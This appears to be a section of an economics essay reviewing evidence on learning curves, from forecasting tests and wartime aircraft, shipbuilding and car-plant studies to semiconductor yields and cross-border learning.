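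An earlier experiment, *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), put 122 people, mostly business students at MIT, in charge of such a firm. They launched a new product against a simulated competitor and set a price and a capacity target each quarter for almost ten simulated years. Both firms followed an 80% curve, and new capacity took a year to arrive on average. Word of mouth brought in customers quickly until few first-time buyers were left and sales fell to replacement purchases. The elasticity of demand for the whole industry was below 1, so its loop strength was under 0.32, and word of mouth drove the boom far more than learning did.

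The participants' average profit was less than 24% of what they would have earned by following a simple rule: extrapolate recent sales, aim for half the market and price at 25% above cost. The rule beat the participants in 492 of 565 trials. In a typical first attempt, one participant kept raising his capacity target after orders had peaked and lost $475 million. When word of mouth was strong and repeat purchases were few, participants lost an average of $121 million, while the rule made $229 million.

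Players improved with practice, from 13% of the rule's profit in their first attempt to 63% in their fifth. But their average profit was no higher in the fifth attempt than the fourth, and experience did not make them better at handling the markets with the strongest booms. Paich and Sterman found that players had mostly learned roughly how large the market would get, and had hardly learned to allow for the growth in demand before new capacity arrived.

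## What comparisons across many products show

Every calculation with Wright's law needs a value for the learning exponent b, which researchers usually estimate from past costs and output. Two large studies tested how well such estimates predict later costs, and whether they do better than assuming that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year.

### Forecasts tested on the past

Nagy and colleagues collected yearly cost and output figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years, and the costs, many of which were actually prices, were adjusted for inflation. The team compared six formulas: Wright's law, the generalized Moore's law, Goddard's formula, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a mixture of Wright's and Goddard's formulas, and a mixture of Wright's and Moore's. Goddard's formula uses only the current year's output, which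 would make sense if economies of scale alone explained the changes in cost.

They tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a point in the past. They chose a year, fitted each formula only to earlier data, forecast the costs of later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for every possible pair of starting and target years, which gave 37,745 forecast errors.

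Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The team modeled how errors grow and estimated that a typical forecast was off by a factor of roughly 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty. The choice of formula made little difference, and accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

Goddard's formula did worse than the others over short periods. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that cumulative output contains information that yearly output lacks, and that firms therefore learn from experience. But the formula wasn't much worse, so they thought scale mattered too. The clearest test would be a product whose yearly output fell while its cumulative output kept rising, and their data had few such products.

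Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test on their 51 products, forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data at a time. They related the yearly change in cost to the yearly change in experience, so that each forecast started from the latest known cost. Wright's law was again only slightly more accurate. When one law predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. For solar panels, the two laws' central forecasts were almost identical.

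Wright's law had an advantage in these tests, because its forecasts used the output that firms actually went on to produce. It is therefore a little surprising that the law didn't win by more, but the mathematics explains why. Suppose experience grows at a steady rate, and a forecaster fits either law to m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance of the forecast error is then

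σ²·(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock to cost. The first term comes from new shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from having estimated the rate of progress from only a few years of data. With five yearly changes and a ten-year forecast, the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, so the typical error is √30, or about 5.5, times a typical yearly shock.

If experience grew at a varying rate in the past, b is easier to estimate, and the second term shrinks for Wright's law. Experience with solar panels grew more unevenly than experience with most products, yet for them the term shrinks by only about 15%, which reduces the typical ten-year error by about 5%. So even if Wright's law were exactly true, it could hardly have beaten a time trend by a wide margin on data like these, and we would expect a near tie whether or not experience causes costs to fall.

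The choice of products also limits what these studies can show. Lafond and colleagues took their cases from published experience curves, starting from a list of technologies that had already shown significant improvement, and they warn of a strong sample bias. The data are therefore little help in estimating how often a product fails to get cheaper as its makers gain experience.

### The spread of learning rates

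Learning exponents vary widely across products, which suggests that learning may not be a similar process everywhere. In Lafond and colleagues' sample, they range from 0.07 for wind turbines to 2.83 for automobiles, which correspond to learning rates of 5% and 86%. The median is about 0.6, a learning rate of 34%, and the middle half of the products have learning rates between 23% and 44%. The 80% curve from the early aircraft industry, a learning rate of 20%, is therefore well below what is typical in this sample.

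Some of this spread probably has little to do with learning, as a few of the products show:

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in experience | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.59 | 83% |
| Geothermal electricity | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.91 | 47% |
| Memory chips | 44.6% | 63.4% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Beer | 3.6% | 14.6% | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 0.07 | 5% |

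(The rates are continuously compounded, and the milk series uses a measure of performance in place of cost.)

Apart from memory chips, the products improved at similar rates, between 2% and 5% a year. Their exponents differ by a factor of more than 30, mainly because experience grew much faster for some than for others. Taken literally, milk's exponent means that doubling the world's cumulative milk production would cut the cost of milk by 83%, but at the observed growth rate, cumulative production would take about a century to double. It seems more likely that dairy farming improved by about 2% a year for reasons only loosely connected with how much milk farmers had already produced.

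Lafond and colleagues' large estimates of earlier experience for slow-growing products add to the problem because they lower the measured growth of experience, which raises the exponent. Memory chips fit the learning explanation better because costs fell and production experience grew very quickly, but falling prices could also have caused output to grow.

### How a time trend can pass for learning

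Nordhaus used the growth equations from the previous section to work out how far an estimated exponent can be from the true one. A researcher who plots the logarithm of price against the logarithm of experience measures the rate at which price falls divided by the rate at which output grows. With h and z again standing for the outside trends in cost and demand, this ratio is

β = (h + bz)/(εh + z)

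Subtracting the true exponent gives the bias:

β − b = h·(1 − εb)/(εh + z)

The estimate is unbiased if h is zero. It is too high if h is positive and the loop strength εb is below 1, as εb seems to have been for most of the memory chips in the previous section.

In Nordhaus's example, the elasticity is 1, demand grows by 4% a year for reasons unrelated to price, and cost falls by 1% a year for reasons unrelated to experience. With no learning (b = 0), the estimate of b is still 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, so the industry appears to have a learning rate of 13%. If b is really 0.25, the estimate is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4, which gives an estimated learning rate of 24% when the true rate is 16%.

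When z is zero, so that all growth in sales comes from lower prices, the estimate β equals 1/ε whatever the value of b. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes an imaginary solar industry of this kind. Its costs fall by 20% every two years for outside reasons, and each 20% price cut doubles sales. Cumulative output therefore doubles every two years, and the industry's data fit an 80% learning curve perfectly even though experience has no effect on cost.

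By the same formula, the bias is small when demand grows fast relative to outside progress. If demand in Nordhaus's second example grew by 30% a year instead of 4%, with outside progress still at 1%, the estimate would be 0.085/0.31, or 0.27, close to the true 0.25. Estimates for new products with fast-growing markets are therefore somewhat more reliable, but only if outside progress is slow, and for electronics it may well not be.

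Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 broad American industries, including farming, railways, textiles and computers, with data going back to 1947 or 1959. He measured progress by how fast each industry's prices fell relative to hourly earnings. Only 4 of the 34 exponents were between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible. The median was 1.16, which would mean costs fall by 55% with each doubling of experience, and the highest was 10.1. Many of these industries were old and large when the data began, so their experience grew slowly and even modest progress from other causes could produce a huge exponent. The results are therefore a strong reason to distrust exponents estimated for mature industries, but a weaker reason to distrust those estimated for single new products.

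Including both experience and a time trend in the same regression rarely separates their effects, because the logarithm of experience usually rises in nearly a straight line over time. The regression can then overestimate one effect and offset the error with the other. When Nordhaus added a time trend for his 34 industries, the new exponents were almost uncorrelated with the old ones (the correlation was 0.009). For American business as a whole between 1948 and 2007, the exponent rose from 0.28 to 2.15. With an exponent of 2.15, learning alone would have cut costs by about 8% a year. Productivity actually rose by about 1% a year, so the regression implies that everything other than learning was lowering it by about 7% a year. Nagy and colleagues had similar trouble with a model that combined Wright's and Moore's laws. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that they dropped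 it from the comparison.

Random events can also bias a regression. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next. Demand was elastic, meaning that buyers responded strongly to price. Regressions on the simulated data found an effect of experience, although the simulation included none. This makes sense because persistently low costs also increase sales, so experience builds up faster when costs happen to be low.

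### The Second World War as a natural experiment

To separate the effect of experience from the effect of time, researchers need data in which output changes for reasons unrelated to cost, and preferably falls as well as rises. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found both conditions in American military production during the Second World War.

Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the military ordered what it needed to fight. In 1940, officials used twelve criteria to place contracts, including price. By March 1942 they used three: fast delivery, saving the best factories for the hardest work, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "a war cannot be run like an industry". Factories were often working at full capacity, so manufacturers couldn't simply sell more by cutting their costs.

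Cost had some influence on orders. Manufacturers with good records could hope for further contracts, and the government may have preferred the cheaper of two similar aircraft. But the government couldn't replace ships or ammunition with cheap aircraft, and it needed almost every manufacturer it could find. The assumption that cost didn't drive demand therefore seems much safer here than for an ordinary consumer product.

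Orders also rose, levelled off and fell as the war progressed, so experience did not grow smoothly and exponentially. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked in September 1943, four months after it began, and had dropped sharply by the next spring. The hours needed to build each car kept falling, which would be hard to explain by scale alone.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three sets of records. The first contains 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, 124 for aircraft and the rest for ships and products made by Ford. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products. The third consists of ten monthly indices of prices in War Department contracts. They left three of these indices out of their main estimates. Two were totals, and the third was for the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, whose prices had risen.

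They then estimated how much cost fell with experience, with and without a time trend shared by all products in the set:

| Records | Fall in cost per month | b without a time trend | b with a time trend | Share of the fall due to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 0.253 | 0.217 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 0.098 | 0.055 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 0.189 | 0.106 | 54% |

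Experience accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in labour hours, but less than half of the fall in unit costs and contract prices. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that experience and outside progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions". When the regression includes a time trend, the learning rates are about 14% for labour hours, 4% for unit costs and 7% for contract prices, all below the classic curve's 20%. After controlling for experience and time, the study found that the rate of output had almost no further effect on cost.

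The labour figures are the most robust, because they hardly change when each product is allowed its own time trend. The effect of experience on contract prices disappears under the same test, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the original figure. But labour hours are also the least complete measure of cost, since they fall when a factory replaces workers with machines, even if total cost doesn't. The 523 unit costs seem the better guide to how much cheaper a product becomes, although there are only two observations for each product.

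Results for all three sets also depend on how much experience manufacturers had before the war, which the researchers had to estimate. Other reasonable assumptions often raised the share attributed to the time trend, up to about 70%. That share also rose slightly when the researchers let old experience lose some of its value.

The meaning of the time trend is less clear. In the labour data it is a fall of 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year, compared with the 1% a year that Nordhaus found for American business after the war. Ordinary technical progress can hardly explain such a fast fall. Likely causes include new machinery and the spread of methods between factories. The spread of methods would be a kind of learning, though not from a product's own experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for such spillovers by adding total war production to the regression, but the results were inconsistent.

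### What experience stands for

These results are the best evidence across many products that producing more of something lowers its cost. They are averages, though, and the effect varied widely between products. Most of the wartime products had fairly stable designs, while many modern learning curves cover a series of new designs.

Ilzetzki, an economist at the London School of Economics, used newly digitized records to study American wartime aircraft plants. He isolated the effect of demand in another way, using changes in military strategy that altered how many aircraft of each type the military wanted but had no obvious direct effect on how efficiently a particular plant worked. He found that higher demand raised productivity, mainly in plants already short of capacity, and he calls this "learning by necessity". These plants improved their production methods, bought more parts and work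 from other firms, and reduced absenteeism.

Ilzetzki's results support the claim that demand can cause improvement, but they don't fit Wright's law very well. If experience alone were responsible, building an extra hundred aircraft should lead to about as much improvement at a plant with spare capacity as at one struggling to keep up. The results suggest that the pressure to produce also matters, which cumulative output does not measure.

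Cumulative output can also rise alongside research, so a firm that cuts costs through research can have the same learning curve as one whose workers learn from practice. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite a study of a large chemical manufacturer by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who found that cost followed experience most closely for products on which the firm had run specific research projects. Their explanation was that past output affects how much a firm expects to make in future, and a firm that expects to make more has more reason to pay for research into cutting costs. The wartime study had no monthly research figures for individual products, so it could not separate this effect from learning on the factory floor.

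## What happened inside aircraft, ship and car plants

Comparisons across many products rarely separate the effects of practice from those of new machinery, research or pressure to deliver. A single plant's records are more useful because they cover what it bought, whom it hired and how it arranged the work. The best-known records come from American aircraft factories and shipyards of the Second World War. Economists first read them as evidence of learning by doing, and later researchers returned to the archives to find out who or what had learned.

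Alchian (1963), in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*, recalls that wartime aircraft data showed a mistake in how analysts estimated the cost of weapon systems in 1948. They had related cost to the rate of output and ignored how many units the factory had already made. Alchian finished his study for RAND by 1949. He thought it indisputable that direct labour costs fall as the number of units rises, but he questioned how far planners could rely on the progress curve for forecasts. The curve did not reliably predict labour hours at the 22 airframe factories he studied.

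### Boeing's B-17 plant

One of those 22 factories was Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, the main source of the B-17 heavy bomber. Mishina studied it in detail because it made essentially one product for one customer, over a period too short for general technical progress to matter much.

Boeing delivered the first five mass-produced B-17s in September 1941. They took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, meaning hours worked by the people who made and assembled the airframe. By August 1944 the average was 15,316 hours. Monthly output peaked at 362 airplanes in March 1944. Boeing then began converting the plant to the larger B-29, and the 100 B-17s it delivered in December 1944 took 21,357 hours each.

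The price the government paid fell 40%, from $242,200 for the first of these airplanes to $144,824 for the last, whereas labour hours at their lowest had fallen 89%. Materials made up most of an airplane's cost, and the later airplanes carried more equipment.

A simple fit of Wright's law to the 40 months of data gives a learning rate of 27.9%. But the errors follow a pattern, especially in 1944, which suggests that the formula leaves something out. Mishina therefore added capital per hour of labour, to allow for investment, and the current month's output, to allow for scale. He then added the plant's highest monthly output so far.

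| Variables in the regression | Exponent on cumulative output | Fall in hours per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output only | 0.472 | 27.9% |
| Also capital per hour and current output | 0.291 | 18.3% |
| Also record monthly output | 0.052 | 3.5% |

With all the variables included, the effect of cumulative output is too small to distinguish from zero. Cumulative output can only rise, so Wright's law cannot explain the 39% increase in hours per airplane at the end of 1944. When production falls, record output stays the same, and the loss of scale can then explain the increase. Under Mishina's alternative, which he calls "learning by stretching", a plant learns when it produces faster than it ever has and learns little from repeating an old pace.

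The statistics alone are too weak to establish this. While production was expanding, record output and current output were almost the same, so the test depends on nine months of cutbacks at one plant. Boeing was also converting the plant during those months, and Mishina concedes that the confusion might have hidden further learning. Hours per airplane kept falling until August, five months after output peaked, which counts against a theory in which learning stops when output stops setting records. The plant may also have lost some of its expertise, since *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 1999) found that experience in aircraft production loses value over time.

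The evidence from the factory floor is more persuasive. Boeing had made 69% of its wartime investment in the plant by the end of 1941 and 96% by the end of 1942, yet the labor hours per airplane kept falling for most of another two years. It had equipped the plant to make 75 airplanes a month and eventually made nearly five times as many. Engineers changed the design more than 1,500 times, but mostly to meet requests from the battlefield, and the extra guns made the airplane harder to build. Boeing also had little to learn from other B-17 manufacturers, because it was teaching them.

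The skill of individual workers doesn't explain much either. Many of the experienced craftsmen joined the armed forces or became supervisors, and Boeing had to lower its hiring standards. The number of women it employed rose from fewer than 1,000 in 1941 to 16,000 by early 1944. When the plant performed best, most of its workers had held a factory job for only a year or two. They surely improved, but they did not stay long enough to build up skill over the whole programme.

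Airplanes did move through the building faster. The time each one spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944. The number of airplanes in progress equals monthly output multiplied by that time. At the peak rate of 362 a month, Boeing therefore had about 174 airplanes in progress, while the slower pace would have required room for about 536. Since the building had no room to spare, Boeing could raise output only by moving airplanes through it faster.

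It did this partly by dividing the work into more, smaller sections, so that more people could work on the same airplane without getting in each other's way. Cranes carried the large pieces between sections, and a piece could move only when the next section had a free place for it, so any delay was immediately visible. Better templates and written procedures also reduced the number of parts that didn't fit. This mattered because assembly took about 80% of direct labour hours, and much of that time went on correcting earlier mistakes. At other bomber plants, managers found that handling took up more than 70% of the time a part spent in production. Mishina concludes that most of the savings came from cutting the hours workers had spent waiting, moving things or fixing them.

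In his account, the people who learned were the managers who coordinated the flow of parts. Production planning and control grew from 200 people in January 1939 to 2,960 in January 1945, although the later figure includes staff for the B-29. Because these employees do not count as direct labour, the learning curve leaves out some of the work behind the improvement.

The economist Ross Thomson, commenting on Mishina's study, accepted this explanation for the period after mid-1942 but not for the months before. Labour productivity grew by about 14% a month for the first nine months, roughly tripling, and by about 4% a month for the next 26, nearly tripling again. Thomson attributed much of the early gain to new mass-production equipment, larger scale and methods that Boeing had probably picked up from other firms, so investment is hardest to rule out as a cause in the period when productivity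 grew fastest.

Unlike Boeing, Ford put its knowledge into heavy dies, fixtures and conveyors before it began producing the similar B-24 bomber at Willow Run in Michigan. The plant was highly efficient once it worked, but sorting out the details took so long that the war ended before it reached full capacity. Mishina regards the falling costs of such a plant as an adjustment towards what its designers had planned, with no further progress after that. A chart of labour hours could look much the same for Ford as for Boeing.

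### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a standard cargo vessel that American yards built to replace and expand the merchant fleet. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of them over four years, the largest production run of a single ship design. Output per worker grew by an average of 40% a year for three years. The economist Leonard Rapping made the case for learning in 1965, using data from fifteen yards and a formula that relates output to its possible causes:

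output = A·e^(λt)·W^α·L^β·x^γ

Here W is the number of shipbuilding berths in a yard, L is hours of labour, x is the yard's cumulative output, and λ allows for progress from time alone. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each factor, and A is a constant. Rapping's estimates of γ averaged 0.23, so a doubling of experience went with about 17% more output from the same labour and berths. Time had no significant effect. The economist Robert Lucas later called the Liberty ship data "the best evidence I know of" on productivity change on the job, largely because the experiment seemed clean.

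Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, tested how clearly the Liberty ship record shows learning. He used government archives on Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles that built 336 of the ships. Its first ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days, and its last took 474,857 hours and 48 days. As at Boeing, labour hours fell much more than total cost. Hours per ship fell by 73%, while the cost per ship fell by 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million.

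Rapping had measured capital by the number of berths, which hardly changed at any one yard even as the yards kept adding other equipment. The initial funding for Calship's 14 berths and their supporting facilities was only a third of its total investment. The government approved another $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding after workers had started 19 ships, and $1.9 million, mainly for cranes that could lift larger sections, after they had started 50. These additions let the yard assemble more of each ship away from the berth, where the work was easier and machines could do some of the welding. Because equipment accumulated along with ships, a regression that omits equipment wrongly attributes its effect to experience.

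Experience may have shown managers what equipment to buy, in which case the investment was itself partly a result of learning. Thompson answers that the big additions closely followed sudden expansions of the shipbuilding programme, such as the one after the attack on Pearl Harbor. This explains when the yards got the money, but not how they knew what to spend it on. Thompson also reports that Vice Admiral Vickery, a senior official in the programme, went from yard to yard telling managers what others were doing better, and often suggested new equipment himself. So at least some of the investment drew on experience, though often that of another yard.

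The archives also show that Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, less than five months after work on the yard began, and that crews built the early ships among unfinished facilities. Part of the apparent learning therefore came from completing the yard. Thompson estimates that perhaps half of the growth in productivity reflects how inefficiently the first dozen or so ships were built.

Some of the speed also came from lower quality rather than from learning to build the same ship with less labour. A Liberty ship contained almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welders earned more for working faster. Poor supervision and defective welds contributed to fractures in more than 10% of the fleet, some of them disastrous. Ships built in more productive periods were more likely to crack.

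In this 1997 draft, Thompson concluded that learning by doing explained almost none of the gain once these factors were counted. In the version he published in 2001, he attributed about half of the gain to learning. The later conclusion seems more plausible, because much of the investment may have depended on knowledge gained in production. Either way, experience had a much smaller effect than the simple curve suggests.

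A yard could also learn from ships it had not built, as Vickery's visits illustrate. Thornton and Thompson (2001), in *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, found that such spillovers were a significant source of productivity growth in wartime shipbuilding, possibly larger than a yard's own experience, even though each yard's experience did little for any other yard. The two findings are compatible because there were so many other yards. For every Liberty ship that Calship built, the rest of the industry built about seven. If, hypothetically, Calship learned a fifth as much from a ship built elsewhere as from one of its own, it would still have learned 1.4 times as much in total from other yards' ships as from its own.

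### Plants under pressure

Another problem for the wartime studies is that productivity may have caused experience. The government needed aircraft quickly, so it had reason to order more from the plants that seemed most able to deliver. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found signs of this in records from 61 aircraft plants. Production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive over the previous twelve months. A standard learning curve would treat all of that difference as an effect of experience.

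He therefore relied on changes in demand that followed military strategy, measured by national output of the same broad type of aircraft at other plants. Each additional 1% of this demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year, even after he allowed for floor space and longer operating hours. The gain in output per hour was about 60% larger in plants that had already been using their equipment intensively.

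Plants short of capacity seem to have raised productivity partly by adopting mass-production methods. Before 1940, manufacturers built aircraft almost by hand to each customer's specifications. A Ford executive who visited one factory compared the work to a tailor's. Ilzetzki searched newspapers and company reports for the adoption of assembly lines and other mass-production methods, and found them at nearly half of the plants by the end of the war. Among plants that had started the war short of capacity, those that had produced more tended to adopt more new methods a year later. There was no such association among plants with spare capacity.

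Strained plants also sent more work to outside workshops when demand rose. In the median plant, the share of labour hours done elsewhere rose from about 10% to 30% over the war. Surprisingly, absenteeism increased less in plants where people already worked long hours. Managers had tried to improve attendance with cash prizes, childcare and transport to work, and Ilzetzki suggests these efforts may have worked.

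As in Mishina's study, plants improved most when demand pushed them beyond what they could comfortably produce. This is probably because a plant with idle machines can meet a new order by running them longer, while a plant already working at its limit has to find a better method. However, Ilzetzki does not reject learning by doing. Current and cumulative output move so closely together that he could not cleanly separate their effects, and his results would also fit a plant that learns from experience but forgets quickly. The pooled wartime data are evidence against an effect of scale, because the rate of output had almost no effect once experience and time were taken into account.

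### A car assembly plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) follows a modern car plant through the production of about 190,000 cars in one year. The manufacturer had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and organized the workers into teams. It made no major changes to the equipment during the year, so new investment cannot explain the improvement the way it can in the shipyards.

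The plant's computer system recorded defects at several hundred steps in the assembly of each car. Levitt and colleagues counted these instead of labour hours because the speed of the line depended partly on demand and holidays. Defects fell from about 70 per car when regular production began in August to about 20 eight weeks later, and to about 10 by the end of the production year.

The fall in defects fits a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, so defects drop by 19% with each doubling of cumulative output and by half with each tenfold increase. Cumulative output grew a hundredfold in the first eight weeks, for which the formula predicts a fall from 70 to about 18, close to what happened. Adding a time trend did not weaken the effect of cumulative output, which makes this plant better evidence of learning than mature industries, where a time trend can be mistaken for learning.

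Separate inspections of finished cars make it unlikely that the workers had simply stopped reporting problems. Inspectors checked 15 to 20 randomly chosen cars a day, and the cars' defect scores fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks. The most serious faults declined fastest, which suggests the plant was deliberately working on the faults that mattered most to customers.

Seven weeks after production started, the manufacturer added a second shift, whose workers had spent a week watching the first shift at their stations. The second shift's defect rate was slightly below the first's from the beginning, and it averaged 5–10% lower over the year. This suggests that the knowledge was not mainly in the first workers' memory and skills, because the newcomers would then have repeated many of the same early mistakes. The first shift's defects rose by about 15% while the second was getting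 started, perhaps because people who had been fixing the first shift's problems were busy helping the new one.

A fifth of the stations accounted for more than 80% of all defects, and a station that had many defects on one shift usually had many on the other, even though different people worked there. Defects rose only slightly when more workers were absent. Levitt and colleagues calculated that holding absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have reduced defects by about 1%.

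They conclude that most of the knowledge was in the plant's equipment and organization. Each team had a whiteboard on which workers noted problems, and managers came by about every two weeks to fix the ones they could at reasonable cost. When they adjusted a tool or changed a procedure, everyone who worked at that station benefited. This explains how a new shift could gain the benefit of months of earlier learning within a week.

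The evidence on absences is weaker than the evidence from the second shift. Team members rotated through related tasks and could cover for a missing worker, so knowledge the team shared would survive an absence even if no machine or manual contained it. The second shift had no such colleagues to rely on after its week of watching the first shift. The first shift may have taught it everything in that week, but this would not explain why the second shift then did better than the first.

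The power law may also have a simpler cause than experience. Levitt and colleagues point out that manufacturers often do better to run a new line slowly while staff find and fix problems, and then speed it up. Defects would fall as cumulative output rose, but the cause would be the time and attention spent fixing problems. Experience with production would still matter, because people have to see problems before they can fix them, but managers would have to use that opportunity to improve the plant.

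### Whether plants got better at improving

In all these plants the gains were large and came fastest at the start. Much of the improvement depended on investment, redesigned work or managers' attention. Most plant records do not measure whether a plant also got better at finding improvements, as Good's argument requires. The car plant provides a rough test because it launched three versions of its car in one year. If the plant had been getting better at learning, the later launches should have gone more smoothly.

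The second version started with more defects than the first had by then, but fewer than the first had at its own launch. It caught up within four weeks, so some knowledge had clearly carried over. The third version still had about 16 defects per car in the last twelve weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for the others, and its launch temporarily raised defects on the first version by almost 30%. The learning exponent was about 0.33 for the first version and about 0.2 for the later two, partly because the plant had already solved some problems and had less to gain. The third version was also a more specialized car. Even so, there is no sign in these figures that learning was speeding up.

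The plant had fewer defects because fewer arose in the first place, not because it got better at keeping them from spreading. A defect on one car raised the number of defects on at least the next 15 cars, probably because workers who stopped to fix it had less time for the cars behind. This effect was as large at the end of the year as at the beginning.

Boeing's record suggests the same. Monthly gains in labour productivity fell from about 14% to 4%, while the number of people planning and controlling production grew enormously. Many of them were needed just to keep a larger operation running, so their number doesn't measure the effort spent on improvement. But if the plant had been getting better at improving itself, we would expect the gains to speed up as managers gained experience.

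## Semiconductors: fast learning that restarts with each product generation

A chip factory improves as its staff trace defects to their causes and remove them, much as workers did at the car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied. But every few years chipmakers replace the product and much of the process for making it, which gives their engineers a new set of defects to find. Each product's learning curve flattens, yet chips as a whole improved exponentially for decades.

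### Yield

Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A wafer holds dozens to thousands of identical chips and goes through hundreds of operations, such as coating, etching and baking. A speck of dust at any stage can ruin a chip. Yield is the share of output that works. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, distinguish line yield, the share of wafers that survive the process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests.

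If a finished wafer costs W and holds N chips, of which a share Y work, then

cost per working chip = W/(N·Y)

Raising the yield from 10% to 90% therefore cuts the cost ninefold. Irwin and Klenow describe roughly this range for memory chips, with up to 90% of output flawed early on and less than 10% later. On an 80% curve, a ninefold fall takes about ten doublings of output. After that, even a perfect yield would cut the cost by only another 10%, so a chipmaker can't keep following the curve through yield alone.

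If defects land randomly and any one of them ruins a chip, then

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. For a chip of one square centimetre, going from 10% to 90% means reducing defects from 2.3 per square centimetre to about 0.1.

Appleyard and colleagues explain that finding the cause of a failure takes considerable time because the manufacturing process has so many steps, many of which rest on know-how rather than science. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yield, not incidentally from volume. Production still matters because it gives engineers failures to study. But the same study found that new processes drew engineers away from debugging existing ones, which slowed learning on the existing processes.

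### What carried over between memory chips

Irwin and Klenow's average learning rate of 20% comes from quarterly shipments by 32 firms. Their data cover seven generations of memory chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, each with four times the capacity of the one before. The estimated rates ranged from 10% to 27%. Adding a time trend left the average at about 18% but changed some individual estimates a lot. The one-megabit chip's rate fell from 18.4% to 1.3%, while the four-megabit chip's rose from 18.7% to 31.5%. The average is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any one chip.

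To measure spillovers, Irwin and Klenow counted each firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. They estimated that fraction at about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made as from a chip a rival made. The rival's country made no clear difference. Rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so their combined output added more to the firm's experience than its own output did.

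Much less learning carried over from one generation to the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable effect in only two of the seven cases they tested. Experience with 4-kilobit chips helped firms make 16-kilobit chips, and experience with 256-kilobit chips helped them make one-megabit chips. New firms could also break into the market, and seven did so between the 16-kilobit and 64-kilobit generations, while five firms left.

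Each generation may still have built on knowledge from earlier ones. The test measures whether output of old chips counts as experience with the new chip. It would not detect knowledge that lowered every firm's starting cost, because the model estimates a separate starting cost for each firm and generation.

*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of memory chips, found that learning was strongest early in a chip's life. It also found less learning overall once it accounted for firms making several products at once.

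### Learning across products and borders

More recent evidence comes from foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses 17,089 survey responses from foundries' customers, covering 2004 to 2019. Customers reported the price they paid for wafers and the foundry's country, but not its name. The study therefore treats each country as a single supplier and infers costs from prices. It excludes memory chips.

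The estimated learning rate in the February 2026 revision depends heavily on what counts as experience:

| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own output of the same product | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other products | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same product | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Price trends explain the difference. Taiwan and Japan were early producers of 90-nanometre chips (named for the size of their features), and their prices started high and fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which fell slowly. China seems to have learned very little if only a supplier's own output counts, but if it could also learn from Taiwan and Japan, it had already done much of its learning before it started production.

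In the full model, a unit of a supplier's own output adds about seven times as much experience as a unit of the same product made abroad. The 22% figure is the fall in cost when all relevant experience doubles. If the rest of the world has made seven times as many of a product as one country has, and only that country doubles its cumulative output, its cost falls by only about 14%, ignoring experience from other products.

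According to NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), the first version of the study used data up to 2015 and put the learning rate at 3.4% for a single product and about 4.7% with learning across a supplier's products. It had already found substantial learning across borders. The single-product estimate has hardly changed since, but the estimate that includes a supplier's other products has more than doubled, so this second estimate is probably less reliable than its confidence interval suggests.

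The cross-border effect may also reflect better equipment rather than learning by doing in the strict sense. Foundries around the world buy machines from the same few suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, and improved machines would lower latecomers' costs from the start. Goldberg and colleagues accept that their estimate may include the effect of such improvements.

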